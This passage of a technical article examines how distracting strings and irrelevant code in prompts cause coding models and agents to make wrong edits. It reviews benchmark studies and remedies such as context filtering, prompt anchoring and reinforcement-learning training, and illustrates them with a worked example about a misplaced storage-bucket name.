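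Newer models find the right sentence much more reliably. Banerjee and colleagues gave several models NoLiMa-style questions about texts of up to a million characters, with 16 cases at each length. On the harder questions, GPT-5 got at least 14 right at every length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 14 right at 10,000 characters but only 8 at 700,000. A typical file in the EDIT-Bench data is very roughly 20,000 characters long, and both models got all 16 right at that length, so length alone is unlikely to make a current model overlook a setting in an ordinary file. But the texts were novels, which don't contain dozens of similar names as source files do.

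According to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), accuracy falls as the prompt gets longer even when the model retrieves the evidence perfectly. Neither form of the retrieval explanation accounts for this drop.

### What the explanations predict

Taken alone, the attention explanation makes none of the following predictions about the upload example:

- **If the search failed**, adding the settings line should fix the edit even though the archive function is still there. Deleting the archive function without adding the settings line should only replace one wrong bucket with another, or with an invented name. The study of old code found both patterns.
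- **If the lookup failed**, the wording of the request should matter. A request that shares words with the settings line should produce fewer errors than one that shares words with the archive function, even if the rest of the prompt stays the same. The NoLiMa results point this way, though they come from ordinary text.
- **If the lookup failed**, the model should also make the same mistake when we ask it to quote the line that sets the upload bucket. If it quotes the right line but still writes `"acme-archive"`, it found the right code and something else went wrong.

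The quoting test isn't conclusive, because models don't always cite what they used. In one test by Banerjee and colleagues that required two pieces of evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 65% of the time and the other 21%. Asking for a quotation can also change the answer. Asking for citations raised some models' accuracy on long texts and lowered GPT-4o's.

Lookup and attention often describe the same error at different levels. For example, the model may look up the wrong bucket because certain heads attend to `"acme` and copy it. If so, changing attention should change lookup, and it does. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) used the question to adjust the token-position signal in attention heads. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average NoLiMa score from 28.5% to 46.1%, and Qwen3-4B's from 16.1% to 25.1%.

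The two accounts differ on cases where a word gains probability although nothing in the question calls for it, such as the random words that Niu and colleagues put in front of questions. Those words weren't plausible answers, so it would be odd to say that the model looked them up by mistake, but the entrainment heads may still have raised their probability.

A failed search is a separate cause of wrong edits, since it happens before the editing model reads the code. But a distracting token can cause a search to fail in a coding agent, where the model writes its own search terms. For example, the word "archive" in a file the agent has already read might make it search for `archive` instead of `upload`. The settings line may then never reach the prompt, and deleting the archive function at that point wouldn't add the missing line.

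## How much do distractors hurt today's coding agents?

Irrelevant text has greatly lowered models' scores on general tests of reasoning and tool use. In tests with real coding tasks, extra context has usually made no clear difference to success rates, but those tests were too small to detect rare errors.

### Large losses outside coding

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to 11 existing tests, none of which involved editing code. The tests covered questions about documents, hard reasoning problems, models' values and biases, and customer-service tasks that require tool calls.

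Each of the 2,766 problems came in a clean version and three others, each with one distractor: a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative". A hard negative is text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows how much of its clean score each model lost.

| Model | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative | Hard negative, ordinary average |
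|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 44.7% |

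The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the 8-billion-parameter model in the bottom row. Lee and colleagues combined the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can reduce sharply. This model's score on one customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for much of the 80.6% drop. The last column uses the ordinary average of the same scores, which fell by 21% to 45% across the models with hard negatives and by 8% to 25% with random documents.

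The damage varied a lot between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 87.3 to 37.4 on questions that require facts from several documents. An invented passage can be mistaken for another source more easily than it can interfere with a calculation.

The customer-service tasks are the closest to a coding agent's work, because the model has to take many steps and use tools. On the retail version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.8 with clean prompts, 70.4 with a random document, 40.0 with an unrelated chat and 25.2 with a hard negative. A task counted only if the model succeeded on every one of several attempts. If there were four attempts, a drop in the success rate per attempt from 93% to 71% would lower the score from 75 to 25.

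Lee and colleagues also turned the models into agents with tools such as a document search and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean prompts but worse on all three kinds of distracting prompt. The researchers suggest that agents accept whatever their tools return, and that a wrong guess at an early step stays in the prompt and causes errors in later steps. A coding agent could make the same mistake by writing "uploads go to acme-archive" in its plan, but a project's tests, unlike a calculator, can expose the wrong guess.

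Google and DeepSeek have released newer generations since these tests, so the exact losses are out of date.

### Did longer reasoning help?

Lee and colleagues sorted the problems by how closely the distractor resembled the question. As the resemblance grew, the models wrote more reasoning and gave fewer correct answers. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so prompt length doesn't explain this. The researchers conclude that more reasoning often hurts performance when distractors are present.

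Long reasoning and wrong answers tend to occur together in these data, but that doesn't show that one causes the other, since a confusing passage could cause both. A better test would keep the distractor the same and vary how long the model may reason. In the experiments with misleading code comments, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average damage, though false hints still badly misled one reasoning model.

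When Lee and colleagues raised the number of distractors (hard negatives) from zero to ten, the models also became less certain, spreading their probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. Each distractor may therefore make it easier for the next one to change which token the model picks.

### Little effect in coding tests

Sam-Bodden tested how much of the surrounding code a model needs when it already has the right files. The tasks were 70 of the 71 SWE-bench Verified issues whose real fix changes more than one file. The prompt always gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 all of the code to be edited. It included the rest of each file in full, as an outline of classes and function signatures, or not at all.

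| Rest of the file | Issues resolved | Average tokens of code |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 19 of 70 | 25,426 |
| Outline | 23 of 70 | 8,629 |
| Deleted | 25 of 70 | 6,876 |

The model resolved four issues only with the outlines and six only with the deletions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75). Sam-Bodden had predicted that outlines would beat deletion. In a follow-up, Sam-Bodden added a short description of which functions the edited code calls. The model resolved 26 issues with the description and 23 in a new run without it, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.375).

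An outline keeps the names of irrelevant functions, so if such names often misled the model, outlines should have done clearly worse than deletion. They didn't, but the sample is too small to rule out a sizeable difference. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 12 percentage points in favour of deletion to 6 in favour of outlines.

The outlines also leave out most string literals, because those are inside function bodies. The fairest test for a string like `"acme-archive"` would compare whole files with deletion. Whole files did worst here, but that may be partly because the shorter prompts also revealed where to edit.

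The code being edited mattered far more than its surroundings. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 answered 45 questions about how certain classes behave. It got 27 right from the source code and only 4 from a summary, whether Sonnet itself or a 3-billion-parameter model wrote it.

Context files are another way to test how extra text affects agents. These files, often named AGENTS.md, contain instructions and notes about a project, and the agent receives them with every task. Much of this text is irrelevant to the task at hand, although it isn't designed to distract.

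*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in Qwen Code. The agents attempted 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. Compared with having no context file, files written by a model lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

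The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when none did. Agents also ran more tests and read more code, and files written by a model raised costs by 20% or more. A name in the prompt can evidently change an agent's behaviour a lot without clearly affecting its success, although here the name came with an instruction to use the tool.

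*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* reports a similar result for newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. On most tasks, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, whatever the context. The failures closest to passing came from implementation mistakes, such as a subtle bug in an otherwise complete feature, not from a missing fact about the project.

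The study estimates the effect of context files at less than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex, but these limits describe only the observed runs. In the study's own simulation, an experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time.

*SWE Context Bench* (2026) gave five coding agents access to records of earlier tasks. When the agents searched the records freely, they often gained little, and irrelevant results sometimes made them less successful than they were with no records. They did best with short summaries of the right earlier task.

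Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than any tested in these studies. The newer models may well resist distraction better, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

### Edits in the wrong place

An agent can also be distracted while looking for the place to edit. Suppose a user says that "new reports are missing from the archive", and the bug is in `save_upload`. The words "reports" and "archive" match `archive_reports`, so the agent might change that function instead.

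Agents often pick the wrong function. *RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 560 real issues from Python projects and asked which files and functions needed changing. When the models could explore only with shell commands, their top five guesses included all the right files for 73% of issues but all the right functions for only 44%. In 44% to 58% of the cases where an agent missed the right function, it had already reached the right file.

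Chai and colleagues use the term "premature anchoring" for when an agent settles on a prominent function, such as one that handles incoming requests, before it looks at the others in the file. They separately count cases where the agent chose the right name in the wrong place, as it would by choosing `Archive.save` instead of `Upload.save`.

Shared words may have caused some of these errors, but the study doesn't test that. A function can also be prominent because of its role in the program. We could test the effect of the name by renaming the wrongly chosen function so that it shares no words with the issue, then checking whether the agent still picks it.

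*BLAgent* (2026) traces about 82% of unresolved issues to a failure to find the right file, function or line. Not all of these failures were the model's fault. In one case, the model named the right function, but the software around it couldn't interpret the answer.

Near-copies of a file hurt agents badly. Li and colleagues also removed a program's reference to the file it should load and asked agents to restore the reference. The agents had to tell the real file from decoys with small changes, such as a reversed condition. The eight models succeeded 28% of the time on average, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 30% and DeepSeek-V3.2 highest at 60%. Giving GPT-5 a general explanation of how the researchers had rearranged the project raised its success rate from 36% to 61%. Real projects do contain old copies of files, but people seldom alter those copies to be confusing.

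Matching names usually help an agent. One issue Chen and colleagues studied concerned Django's `get_FOO_display` method. When the code kept its original names, the agent searched for that pattern and quickly found the faulty code.

In their security study, Chang and colleagues chose names to mislead agents. No public incident report appears to attribute real harm to an agent accidentally copying a name or string. The absence of such reports is weak evidence that this harm is rare, because an investigator would need the agent's original prompt to tell a copied string from any other wrong value.

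### Why the results differ

The large losses and the null results come from very different tests. Hard negatives are designed to resemble the question, so they often make a wrong answer about as likely as the right one. Most code around an edit doesn't resemble the question in this way, and a detailed issue already makes the right answer much more likely. The upload example, with its two bucket names, is closer to a hard negative.

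Coding agents also choose much of what they read. GPT-5 opened only one file in more than half of the issues it resolved in Li and colleagues' unaltered projects. Agents can also reread the code before they change it and run the tests afterwards. But these habits can't explain Sam-Bodden's result, because the model there had to write its edit without running tests or opening more files.

Studies that use SWE-bench Verified may understate the harm from distractors because models can remember the fixes. Chen and colleagues gave four models parts of each issue but no access to the project. For more than 65% of the issues, every model produced specific details that weren't in the prompt, such as the names of the affected files. For more than 18%, every model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests. A model that remembers the fix is unlikely to copy a stray string instead. Sonnet 4.6 wasn't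 among the four, but it may also remember the issues because they are public.

Extra context can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, which would leave the average unchanged.

Even a harmful effect with no such benefits could escape notice if it were rare. Suppose irrelevant code spoils 2% of edits. In 70 tasks, that means one or two extra failures, while about 9% of outcomes change between identical runs anyway. If each task runs once with the irrelevant code and once without it, about 11% of tasks will have different outcomes. The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect is then roughly

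n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.11 / 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Yet a developer who accepts 50 edits a day would get one of these errors every day on average.

### A wrong string that passes the tests

A larger study would still miss errors that its tests don't check for. Suppose the agent has written `bucket="acme-archive"` as the default in `save_upload`, and the project has this test:

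```python
def test_save_upload():
    client = FakeClient()
    save_upload(client, report, bucket="test-bucket")
    assert client.bucket_used == "test-bucket"
```

`FakeClient` records which bucket it receives instead of uploading anything. The test supplies its own bucket, so Python never uses the default and the test passes. A test that leaves out the bucket could pass too, if it only checks that the client received a file. To catch the error, a test has to leave out the bucket and check that the file went to `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET`:

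```python
def test_default_bucket():
    client = FakeClient()
    save_upload(client, report)
    assert client.bucket_used == settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET
```

An agent might write this test itself, but if it already treats `"acme-archive"` as the correct default, it may put that string in the test too.

Test coverage doesn't reveal the gap. In the benchmark Gloaguen and colleagues built, tests ran 75% of the changed code on average, and only 2.5% in the worst case. Coverage tools count a line as covered once Python has run it, and Python runs the line with the default when it loads the file. The wrong string would therefore count as covered even if no test used it.

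Agents sometimes submit work with small errors that their own checks missed. *SWE-Residual* (2026) collects 198 failed attempts that agents had submitted as complete. In the larger of its two sets of tasks, the median attempt passed 98.4% of the benchmark's tests, and just over half of the attempts failed only one to three tests. The researchers selected these attempts, so the figures don't show how common such near misses are.

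The benchmark's tests caught all of those errors. If a benchmark had only the `test-bucket` test for our upload function, it would record the wrong edit as a success, however many tasks it contained. To count the errors that tests miss, researchers would have to plant a known string in each project and search the finished edits for it.

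## What reduces the effect?

Toolmakers can address distractors by changing the code before it enters the prompt, rewording the prompt, changing how the model picks tokens, or changing how it is trained. Most studies of these remedies measured how often the finished code was correct, not how often a distractor got into it, and a remedy can improve the first without changing the second.

### Leaving code out of the prompt

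Early completion tools that used search usually added the results to every prompt. In *Repoformer*, Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) found that this seldom changed the outcome. When they gave the 16-billion-parameter model StarCoder code from other files, it passed the tests on 53 functions it had failed without that code, and failed on 16 it had passed without it. The other 386 results stayed the same.

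Repoformer is a code completion model trained to skip unhelpful searches. It reads the current file, estimates the chance that code from other files would improve the completion, and searches only if the estimate is above a threshold. On lines that call a project's own functions, the 1-billion-parameter version searched 61% of the time and ran 28% faster than when it always searched. The similarity of its completions to the developer's code rose only from 72.0 to 72.7 out of 100. The model it was built from scored 69.2 when it always searched, so the training helped much more than skipping searches did. About one in five of the skipped searches would have improved the completion.

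Skipping a search removes good and bad results together. CodeFilter, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, introduced, judges each retrieved piece of code separately. To create its training data, they scored each piece by how much it changed the probability of the code the developer actually wrote:

score = (log P(right code | file + piece) − log P(right code | file)) ÷ |log P(right code | file)|

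The paper leaves out the absolute value, which would flip the score's sign because log-probabilities are negative. A piece counts as helpful if its score is above 10%, harmful if it is below −5%, and neutral in between. In our earlier invented figures, the right answer had a log-probability of −1.26 with the archive function in the prompt. If that were −0.84 without the function, the score would be −0.42 ÷ 0.84, or −50%, and the function would count as harmful.

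For the same kind of completion, 15% of the retrieved pieces were helpful and 5.6% were harmful. About one in five completions had at least one harmful piece. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model exactly reproduced the developer's code.

| Retrieved code in the prompt | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1% |
| All ten pieces | 47.3% |
| All but the neutral pieces | 47.0% |
| Only the helpful pieces | 49.5% |
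| All but the harmful pieces | 50.0% |

Li and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements of distraction in code completion, and found that the harmful pieces of retrieved code lowered performance by 2.7 percentage points. The neutral pieces, which made up most of the retrieved code, did almost no harm. But they labeled the pieces using the right answer, which a real tool doesn't have.

CodeFilter therefore learns to predict the labels and keeps only the pieces it predicts will help. With the same base model it reached 50.6%, slightly more than removing exactly the harmful pieces did, so the training must have improved the model in other ways too. A fairer test of the filter is to use it to choose code for models that didn't get this training. That raised exact matches by 4.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.1 points for GPT-3.5, but by less than 0.2 points for DeepSeek-R1,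 the best of the eight models. CodeFilter cut the amount of code from other files by about 80%. Generating the completion took 23% to 51% longer, though fewer searches made up for some of that.

The table also shows why filtering is risky. Removing the harmful pieces gained 2.7 points, but removing everything lost 8.2. Without other evidence, a piece is almost three times as likely to help as to harm, so a filter should drop it only when there is good evidence that it is harmful. In the upload example, if a filter dropped the settings line along with the archive function, the model might invent a bucket name.

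Neither method would help if the archive function and the upload function were in the same file, because both filter only code from other files.

### Whole files or compressed ones?

Another way to shorten a prompt is to compress the code by deleting the tokens or lines that seem least useful. In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared this with showing a few whole files. They used 300 recent GitHub issues, each from a different Python project. They gave the model the issue and one selection of code, and it wrote a single fix. For each issue, every method had the same token budget.

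One method shows the model a list of file paths and asks it twice, independently, which files must change. The method keeps the files that appear in both answers and adds short passages from searches that the model requests.

| Code in the prompt | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files chosen by the model | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| Whole functions from a search trained on issues | 43.0% | 45.0% |
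| Files pruned by a model trained for coding agents | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Best of three general compressors | 37.3% | 40.3% |
| Best of three general searches | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| Only the files the real fix changed | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| None | 8.7% | 13.0% |

Compression hurt performance partly because a fix has to quote the code it replaces. When the researchers deleted 20% of the tokens from every line of the code their own method had selected, the share of GPT-5.6's fixes that could be applied to the project fell from 98.0% to 78.7%, and the share of issues resolved fell by 9.7 points. Deleting whole lines was much safer. With one compressor that did this, 44.7% of the issues were resolved when it started from the files the researchers' method had chosen.

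Shared words again led the general searches to irrelevant files. For one issue about error messages in a Python package, the search filled the prompt with the project's issue templates. On more than a quarter of the issues, searches for pieces of code gave GPT-5.6 none of the files it needed to edit.

Two of the experiment's results suggest that extra code did little harm, though the experiment measured overall success rather than distraction. Claude resolved about as many issues with the chosen files and passages (27,100 tokens on average) as with only the files that the real fix changed (12,200). GPT-5.6's success rate was 4.0 points higher with every file named in either answer than with only the files named in both, so leaving out a needed file apparently did more harm than including an unneeded one.

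A full agent might lose less from a bad selection, because it can open a missing file later. This experiment didn't allow that.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. *When Models Edit Too Much* tested such a sentence against over-editing, in which a model fixes a bug but also rewrites code that was fine. In one example, the bug needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Over-editing is a different fault from distraction.

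The researchers planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair. They measured over-editing as

excess = d(model's repair, buggy code) − d(smallest repair, buggy code),

where *d* is the number of tokens that differ, divided by the length of the longer version. They then added the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess among working repairs fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 points. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting improved from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, because it had made small edits from the start.

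This measure wouldn't detect the wrong bucket in our example. Python's tokenizer counts `"acme-archive"` as one token and `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET` as three, so the wrong edit would count as smaller than the right one.

The same instruction might still reduce distraction, since each unnecessary line can add another stray name. It could also increase it if it made the model rely on a misleading string in the existing code. The study tested neither possibility.

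Instructions that target distraction directly have worked less well. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt format that helps models find and use the relevant parts of a long context, testing it outside coding on three small open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. When the distractor was an unrelated chat, the format lowered all three models' average scores. With hard negatives, it raised the two Qwen models' scores by less than a point. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 8.1 points, mostly because the average is a harmonic mean, which is sensitive to low scores, and one very low score rose from 0.8 to 3.5. Shen and colleagues warned models about misleading names, which also protected them only partly.

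I expect a request that names the right value to reduce the effect more than a general warning, which still leaves the model to identify the strings to ignore.

### Amplifying the request

Selective Prompt Anchoring, which Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, introduced, strengthens the request each time the model picks a token. It computes the logits twice, once with the full prompt and once with the request masked, meaning that a nearly meaningless placeholder replaces each of its tokens. The difference shows how much the request changes each logit. The method then amplifies that difference:

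new logit = masked logit + ω × (full logit − masked logit).

If ω is 1, the result is the ordinary logit. Here is an invented example for the token after `bucket=`, with ω set to 1.25:

| Token | Request masked | Full prompt | Difference | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `settings` | 5.0 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 10.625 |
| `"acme` | 9.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.125 |

With the full prompt, `"acme` leads by 0.5 and is about 1.6 times as probable as `settings`. After the adjustment, `settings` leads by the same amount.

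The method works here because the request names `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET`, which raises `settings` far more than `"acme`. A vague request would raise neither by much, so amplifying it would change little. If the user had asked for "Acme's upload bucket", the request might raise `"acme` more than `settings`, in which case the method would make the error more likely.

Tian and Zhang tested five open code models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters on four sets of short programming problems. The share of problems solved rose in all 20 comparisons, by 1.0 to 9.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters gained the most, rising from 73.8% to 83.5% on HumanEval. In the published version, Tian and Zhang (2025) tested six models on six benchmarks and reported gains of up to 12.9%.

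The 2024 gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers appear to have reported results at the best value of ω for each model and benchmark. They were trying to counter the drop in a model's attention to the prompt as it writes more code, and they didn't add any distractors, so the results don't measure how well the method works against a misleading string in a file.

Running the model on two versions of the prompt roughly doubles the computation. The method also needs every token's logit, so the researchers couldn't test it on closed models such as ChatGPT. Switching off entrainment heads, which reduced the pull of distractors in factual sentences, requires even deeper access to the model.

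### Training models to resist distractors

Lee and colleagues also tried three ways to train models on prompts that contained distractors:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** teaches the model to imitate good answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model try its own answers and reinforces those that another model judges correct.
- **Rationale-aware reward** adds a second reward when the model's reasoning copies or paraphrases the helpful information in the prompt.

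The table shows the average scores with hard negatives, again as harmonic means of the 11 tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| With rationale-aware reward | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting skills they already had. The rationale-aware reward beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all nine, though sometimes only slightly. The paper's most impressive result, a rise from 35.7 to 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, seems to be a mistake, because the harmonic mean of the 11 scores the paper lists is 44.6.

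Distractors misled Qwen3-4B's reasoning less and less often as training with the rationale-aware reward went on. Its score on competition mathematics with hard negatives also rose, from 14.4 to 25.5, but this is weaker evidence that the model became less distractible, because it may have become better at mathematics in general.

The researchers also tested three context engineering methods, in which a language model rewrites the prompt or keeps organised notes. These helped little. They often removed only some of the distracting text, and sometimes discarded information the model needed.

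Supervised fine-tuning also did badly in the over-editing study. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed 93% of bugs of the kinds it had trained on but only 46% of other kinds. After reinforcement learning with a reward for small working repairs, it fixed 80% of the kinds it had trained on and 78% of the others.

For distraction in code, the most relevant training study is Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*. Their method, IntentCoder, rewards a model for writing the same identifiers as the developer. The main part of the reward is

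(1 + identifier match) × similarity to the developer's code,

where both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose the right default is `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET`. If the model writes `settings.ARCHIVE_BUCKET`, one of its two identifiers is right and the match is 0.5. If it writes `"acme-archive"`, the match is 0. But if the right default were the string `"acme-uploads"`, neither string would contain an identifier, and only the similarity score could favour the right one. That score would still be fairly high for `"acme-archive"`, because the two strings share several letters.

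Dai and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters and tested them on 3,000 completions in each of two languages. They counted the failures caused by code from other files. These were apparently completions that the models got right without that code and wrong with it.

| Training | DeepSeek-Coder, Java | DeepSeek-Coder, Python | Qwen2.5-Coder, Java | Qwen2.5-Coder, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
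| None | 131 | 130 | 128 | 138 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 117 | 61 | 105 | 113 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78 | 40 | 54 | 62 |
| IntentCoder | 83 | 41 | 58 | 60 |

Failures fell from about 4% of completions to between 1% and 3%, which suggests that training can make a model less distractible. But ordinary reinforcement learning reduced them just as much, so the identifier reward doesn't seem to explain the drop. IntentCoder's advantage was in using helpful code. For example, code from other files turned 701 of the Qwen model's wrong Java completions into right ones with IntentCoder, compared with 548 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

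IntentCoder writes a short piece of reasoning before each completion, which adds less than 25 milliseconds on average. Training the model is the larger burden and requires access to its weights.

### Checking a suspicious edit

Most developers can't retrain their coding model or change how it picks tokens, but they can find out where a suspicious value came from. If a project uses the version-control program Git, this command searches the last saved version for the string:

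```
git grep -n "acme-archive" HEAD
```

If the string appears only in `archive_reports`, it may well have been a distractor. If many functions use it as their default bucket, the model may have followed a convention, and the edit could be right unless the request said otherwise. If the string doesn't appear at all, the model may have invented it or found it outside the saved code, such as in the conversation. For a name like `settings.ARCHIVE_BUCKET`, searching for "archive" is also worthwhile, since the model may have built the name by association.

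Many coding agents show which files they opened, so the developer can check those next. If the agent never opened the settings file, the right name may not have been in its context, and the developer can give it that file. If both names were in its context, the developer can start a new session, so the wrong string doesn't carry over from the old conversation, and name `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET` in the request.

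The developer can test whether the archive function caused the error by making the `"blue-ledger"` swap in a copy of the project and running the original request several times, each in a new session.

Whatever the cause, the corrected edit needs a test like `test_default_bucket`.
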